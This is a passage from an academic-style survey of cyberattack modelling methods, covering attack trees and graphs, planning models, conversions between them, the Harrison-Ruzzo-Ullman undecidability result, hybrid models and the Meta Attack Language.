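Stage models don't fit anywhere on the grid. Placing a model requires knowing what each action needs and what it changes, and the kill chain gives neither for any particular network. It puts exploitation before installation, but doesn't specify which machine the attacker exploits or what the attacker can reach from there. Happa and Goldsmith (2017), in *On properties of cyberattacks and their nuances*, similarly find that linear models often fail to describe lateral movement, simultaneous attacks and how the steps relate.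 ATT&CK can't be placed on the grid either until somebody adds preconditions and outcomes to its techniques. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers usually do this for only some techniques, because including all of them would be impractical.

Attack trees are missing for another reason. The author has already combined the steps, so the computer has no search left to do.

Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a policy, so a trained agent belongs in the same class as its simulator. CyberBattleSim goes in the right-hand column because its defender can take machines back. A language-model agent can't be classified this way because it has no written list of states or actions. Even the models in the bottom row require a list of possible states, so they cannot represent the unbounded uncertainty that CALDERA's developers described.

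The grid also leaves out the defender, although Kordy and colleagues ask about the defender first. Hoffmann omits it mainly because he considers modelling the attacker hard enough. He adds that the game is "basically over" once the defender notices an intrusion. This second reason is reasonable if the blue team can shut the attacker out at once, but less so if the team dismisses the alert or disconnects only one of several captured machines.

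### What each class can answer

| Class | What a node or basic unit stands for | Who supplies the content | Question answered | Question left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kill chain | a phase of an intrusion | analysts, from past intrusions | How far did the attacker get? | Which machine could fall next? |
| ATT&CK | a technique | MITRE, from reported intrusions | What do known attackers do? | Would it work on this network? |
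| Attack tree | a goal or a step towards it | experts, sometimes with a program | Which listed attack is cheapest? | Which attacks are missing from the list? |
| State graph | the whole situation at one moment | a program, from system data | In what orders can an attack unfold? | How would it unfold on a large network? |
| Dependency graph | a condition | a program, from scans and a library of exploits | Which steps could contribute to an attack? | Which steps rule each other out? |
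| Bayesian attack graph | a condition with a probability | a program, plus estimates | How likely is it that F has fallen, given the evidence? | What should the attacker try next? |
| Classical planning | a fully known state | a testing tool and its scans | Which route costs least? | What if a step fails? |
| MDP | a known state, including failed attempts | the same, plus success rates | What should the attacker do after a failure? | What does the failure reveal about the target? |
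| POMDP | a possible state that the attacker can't fully see | the same, plus an initial belief | Is a scan worth its cost? | What if the attacker finds something nobody listed? |
| Language-model agent | nothing fixed | training text and the output of tools | Can this agent break in? | Which paths did it overlook? |

One class of model can often be used to answer questions that another can't, which is a reason to combine models or convert one into another. For example, an attack graph, unlike ATT&CK, can show whether a technique would work against F.

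### What gets lost in conversion

Converting a state graph to a dependency graph replaces whole situations with separate conditions and relies on monotonicity. Suppose the attacker finds a one-time password on W that works on either F or D. In a state graph, using it on F leads to a state in which the password is gone. A dependency graph shows that both F and D are reachable but not that the attacker has to choose between them, and that information can't be recovered from the graph.

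Hoffmann points out that Ammann and colleagues had in effect reinvented the "relaxed planning graph" from planning research. Planners such as FF build this graph using the same simplification, ignoring any facts that an action makes false. FF uses the graph to estimate the distance to the goal, while a security team reads the graph itself.

A program can turn an attack graph into an attack tree by following every path back from one goal. The tree has to copy any step that several paths share, so it can become exponentially larger than the graph. It also loses the graph's other goals and its loops. Konsta and colleagues add that attack trees generally show exploits but leave out the preconditions. The example tree contains step b but not the fact that W can connect to D, so a reader couldn't tell from it that a firewall rule between the two machines would block b.

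The conversion may also need a person, as ATSyRA does, to define the tree's sub-goals, because a list of states contains no such grouping.

**Tree to graph.** Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2021), in *A Novel Approach for Attack Tree to Attack Graph Transformation*, knew of no earlier method for this direction. Their program turns each node of the tree into a move between states and works as follows:

1. Start with two states, "nothing done" and "goal reached", joined by one arrow for the root.
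2. Replace an arrow for an OR node with a separate branch for each child.
3. Replace an arrow for a SAND node with a chain in the given order.
4. Replace an arrow for an AND node with a lattice that contains every possible order of its children.
5. Repeat until only leaves and completed sub-goals remain.

The lattice for an AND node with n children has 2ⁿ − 1 new states. An AND with 20 children would need 1,048,575.

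Applying the rules to the tree OR(AND(a, b), AND(a, c, d)) produces a graph with 15 states, although the network's own state graph has five. The new graph contains eight paths to the goal, but six are impossible because they put steps in the wrong order, such as b before a. The tree doesn't record the order, so the program can't recover it. With SAND in place of AND, only the paths a-b and a-c-d remain.

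Even then, the graph lacks some paths from the original state graph. To limit the number of states, Schiele and Gadyatskaya assume that the attacker completes only one child of an OR node. Step a therefore leads to different states on the branches for b and c. An attacker who takes over W on the branch for b can't switch to c, although the original state graph allows it.

The method has been demonstrated on one small tree. It is intended to let people analyse hand-written trees with tools made for graphs, and compare them with generated graphs to see which attacks each has missed. The comparison seems especially useful because a person may think of attacks that a program might miss, such as bribery, and a program may find a forgotten account.

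Hoffmann shows how to convert a POMDP to an MDP when an exploit's result depends only on the target's configuration. The modeller takes the attacker's initial belief, adds up the probabilities of the configurations in which the exploit works, and uses the total as the exploit's success rate in the MDP. Both models give the first attempt the same chance of success, but only the POMDP uses the result to update the attacker's belief.

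The MDP treats exploits as independent, so it can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chance of success. Suppose two exploits against D each have a success rate of 0.5, and the attacker may try each once. The MDP gives a 0.75 chance of taking over D. If both exploits need the same protection to be off, the second will fail whenever the first does, so the true chance is 0.5. If one works only on the old version of D's software and the other only on the new version, one of them is certain to work, so the true chance is 1.

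**Path to ATT&CK labels.** Labelling the steps of a path does no harm if the report also keeps the path, but a report that keeps only the labels loses much of the path. Step a is labelled Initial Access and Execution, step c Lateral Movement, and steps b and d each Lateral Movement and Collection. Paths a-b and a-c-d therefore have the same set of tactics, and a reader with only that set couldn't tell whether the attacker went through F.

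### Testing the reasons for having no universal method

Wang and colleagues name four obstacles to a single framework for simulating penetration tests:

- Real systems are complex, so the framework has to cover many kinds of behaviour and interaction.
- Technology and threats change quickly, so models need quick updates.
- Researchers and other users have different goals.
- Privacy and security concerns restrict the data that people can use or publish.

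They evidently thought the obstacles could be overcome, since they built AutoPT-Sim as a unified framework. But it unifies only simulations for choosing an attacker's actions, and other tools have to carry those actions out. Other researchers attribute the absence of a universal method to incomplete knowledge and the lack of a common notation. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

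The lack of a common notation is probably the weakest reason that no universal method exists. Lallie and colleagues counted dozens of notations, and many of the differences among them concern which shapes stand for preconditions and exploits. Fault trees and Petri nets have standard notations, so agreement is possible. But it wouldn't produce a universal method, since a standard notation hasn't made large Petri nets any easier for a program to explore.

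Disagreement about meaning is more serious than disagreement about shapes. Konsta and colleagues note that some papers on generating models do not formally define what the resulting models mean. Two tools could draw the same arrow, one using it to mean "happens before" and the other "makes possible". A shared standard could fix this too.

Keeping up with changes in the network is mostly an engineering problem. HARMer needed only seconds to build its model of 100 machines once it had the scans, so a company with fresh data could rebuild its model every night. Change during an attack is harder to handle, because the model then has to represent lost access and disconnected machines. That moves it to the right-hand column of Hoffmann's grid, where computation is more difficult.

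Data are scarce partly because a detailed description of a real network would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues responded by publishing a set of artificial networks and the program that generates them. Researchers can use these to compare algorithms on the same networks, but not to measure how often an exploit works on real machines. Core Security's success statistics show that a company can collect such numbers without publishing anybody's network. More data would improve many of the existing methods, but users would still need to choose among them.

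A better reason why no universal method exists is that attack models have different audiences. Happa and Goldsmith argue that no current model serves everyone who may have to make decisions about a cyberattack, including politicians, lawyers and business owners. Most models are technical, but many of these people need to know about an attack's real-world effects.

But one set of data can serve several audiences. A program could show a manager the route from the internet to D and give an engineer the firewall rules behind it. Wachter describes how graphs with different kinds of node suit different jobs. A graph of machines helps people divide up a network, a graph of vulnerabilities helps them decide what to patch first, and a graph of conditions shows which settings might lead to a break-in. A sufficiently detailed model could produce all three graphs.

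But collecting that detail takes time and money. Happa and Goldsmith point out that an abstract description covers more attacks but is less precise. A program can always remove details from a precise model, but it can't add details that nobody collected. A team that needs a drawing for a meeting has little reason to record the exact software version on every machine. So different purposes lead to different models mainly because time and money are limited.

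Happa and Goldsmith propose attaching notes to an existing model wherever an attack doesn't quite fit, which takes less work than building a new one. They illustrate this with a few generic examples and leave getting feedback from security analysts to later work. The notes would help a person remember an exception, but a program couldn't calculate with them unless they had a fixed meaning.

One form of incomplete knowledge is that the modeller may not know about a weakness in the network. Better scans can reduce this ignorance but can't remove it, because some flaws are still undiscovered. This problem affects every class of model, so it explains why no method is complete but not why there are so many methods. Hoffmann concludes that security teams can't claim "proved safety" when a model contains no attack. To prove safety, the model would have to include at least everything that is possible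 on the real network, which he considers infeasible because modern networks are so large and change so often.

The modeller separately chooses how much the simulated attacker knows, by supplying or withholding the company's records. A single program could simulate both informed and uninformed attackers, but simulating an uninformed one takes far more computation because the program has to consider many possible networks instead of one.

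Limited computation is the strongest reason no universal method exists, and it explains much of why the other reasons matter. If collecting detail took no effort and any model could be solved quickly, a company could build the most realistic model available and derive everything else from it.

### What theory proves

Some of this difficulty is provably unavoidable. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies who can gain which rights on a shared computer. It represents the current rights as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, may grant or delete rights or create or destroy subjects and objects. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right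 into a cell that didn't contain it.

This is very close to an attack model. The checks are preconditions, the changes are postconditions, and the leaked right is the goal.

Harrison and colleagues proved that the general question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The proof uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and rewriting one square at a time. They showed that a system of rights can imitate any such machine:

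1. Each square of the tape becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the squares in order.
2. The symbol on a square becomes a right that the subject has over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and records its current state.
3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old rights and grants new ones.
4. If the machine moves past the last square used so far, the command creates a new subject.
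5. A particular right appears in the table only if the machine reaches its final state.

An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore determine whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians had already proved impossible.

Restrictions make the question easier, but not all of them help enough.

| Restriction | Safety question |
| --- | --- |
| None | undecidable |
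| Commands never take anything away | still undecidable |
| Commands never create subjects or objects | decidable, but probably takes exponential time |
| Each command performs a single operation | decidable; NP-complete if the commands are part of the input |

The result for commands that never take anything away comes from a 1978 paper by Harrison and Ruzzo, which Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* summarises. The same restriction, called monotonicity, makes attack graphs manageable, but Ammann and colleagues' method also works with a fixed list of machines and conditions. Only a limited number of facts can therefore become true, and the program stops when it has found them all. If an attacker could keep creating new accounts, each able to create more, the list would never end.

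The monotonicity assumption also caused an error in the 1976 paper. For commands with a single operation, the proof assumes that deletions do not affect whether a right can leak. Tripunitara and Li showed in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that they can. Suppose every cell already contains the right and no command creates new cells. The right can then leak only if one command deletes it from a cell and another puts it back, which counts as a leak under the 1976 definition. Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof, so the result stands. They also proved that the general question remains undecidable under definitions closer to what people usually mean by safety, such as whether a right can appear where it was absent at the start.

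The theorem rules out a single algorithm for all systems, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues wrote that the result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, since it means only that they must work on restricted or individual cases. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also from 1976, in which the time needed to decide safety is proportional to the system's size.

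The theorem also does not rule out a universal notation. Harrison and colleagues argued that their table and commands could describe almost all the protection schemes anyone had proposed. This notation for access rights was so general that no program could answer the safety question for everything it could describe.

Planning shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale. In the top left cell of Hoffmann's grid, finding the lowest-cost attack on one target is a shortest-route problem, which computers solve quickly. With many targets, captured machines can serve more than one purpose, so the task becomes the Steiner tree problem, which is well known to be hard. Suppose each of two targets costs 4 to attack directly, but capturing a third machine for 3 reduces the cost of each target to 2. This detour costs more than a direct attack for one target (5 against 4) but less for both (7 against 8),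 so a program that planned for each target separately would miss it.

Planning is harder still when actions can change anything. The safety question without creation is a planning problem of this kind, because its commands add and remove facts from a fixed list. General planning is therefore at least as hard. Hidden states enlarge the problem further, which is why Sarraute and colleagues solved a separate POMDP for each machine instead of one for the whole network.

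Better data and standard notation would not change these results, and faster computers would help only a little. If each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, a computer a thousand times faster can handle about ten more facts in the same time.

However, most of these results concern the worst case. They show that some networks are too hard for any known fast method, but not that an ordinary company's network is one of them. The only way to find out whether a method is fast enough for a real network is to try it.

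### The case for hybrids and shared languages

Separate methods also have a drawback, which is that researchers may duplicate work and a security team may wait for an algorithm that already exists in a neighbouring field. Planning researchers and security researchers each worked out the relaxed planning graph. Hoffmann also notes that many attack-tree calculations are equivalent to a problem that AI researchers had studied as formula evaluation, and that he knew of only one pair of researchers who had pointed this out.

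Hybrid methods use a simple model for most of the analysis and a detailed one only where it is needed. This is safest when the simple model can err in only one direction. A dependency graph, for example, can overstate what an attacker could do but not understate it. If it contains no path through a machine, a program can omit that machine from a state graph built from the same data without missing an attack.

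The same idea works for one kind of MDP, in which a successful action only adds to what the attacker has and a failed one changes nothing except that the attacker can't repeat it. Hoffmann shows that if a planner assumes every remaining action will succeed and still can't find a route to the goal, the attacker has no chance. This check takes little computation, so a tool could use it to discard hopeless positions and calculate probabilities only for the rest.

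Replacing a POMDP with an MDP gives no such guarantee, because the MDP's estimate can be too high or too low. A tree converted by Schiele and Gadyatskaya's rules isn't a safe filter either, since it can omit paths that combine steps from different branches.

A hybrid model can also lose information between its parts, because its designer has to choose what passes from one to another. HARMer's two-layer model, for instance, has only one success probability for each host, so it can't record that a host is easier to attack from one machine than from another.

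Shared languages address the work of building models. KTH's *MAL (the Meta Attack Language)* describes a project at the Swedish university KTH to avoid creating a new attack graph for every system of the same type. The Meta Attack Language is a language for writing other languages, each for one kind of system. It works on three levels:

1. The Meta Attack Language provides the general concepts and grammar, without any particular technology.
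2. Experts use it to write a language for one field, including how attacks in that field generally work.
3. A user describes a particular system in that language, and a program generates the attack graph.

Suppose an expert writes a rule that an attacker who controls one machine can log in to any other machine that trusts an account on the first. A user at the example company only has to record that D trusts a backup account on F, and the program automatically adds step d to the graph. It would do the same for any other company with a similar account.

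According to *A Meta Language for Threat Modeling and Attack Simulations*, a simulation can trace the attacker's steps through such a graph and estimate the time until an important asset is compromised. Each step can have a range of possible times instead of one number, which can change the estimate. Suppose that, once the attacker controls W, the direct route to D (step b) takes either 1 hour or 9 hours with equal probability, while the other route (steps c and d together) always takes 4. Both routes always succeed, and the attacker pursues both at once. The attacker then reaches D after 1 hour half the time and after 4 hours otherwise, or 2.5 hours on average. A calculation based only on the routes' average times, 5 hours and 4 hours, would give 4.

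*Towards a Systematic Method for Developing Meta Attack Language Instances* lists existing languages for vehicles (vehicleLang), ordinary computer systems (coreLang) and the electricity industry (powerLang). These languages can share parts. For example, powerLang reuses coreLang because a power company has ordinary office computers as well as equipment that controls the grid.

This is good evidence that researchers can share a grammar and some of the content, but weaker evidence for a universal method. Experts still have to write the rules for each field, and the same paper argues that threat-modelling languages should be highly field-specific. If the experts miss a rule, the graph of every system described in that language has a gap. The times are also uncertain. There is little research on how to set them, so modellers often rely on experts' estimates, and an error in these times in a shared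 language would affect everyone who uses it.
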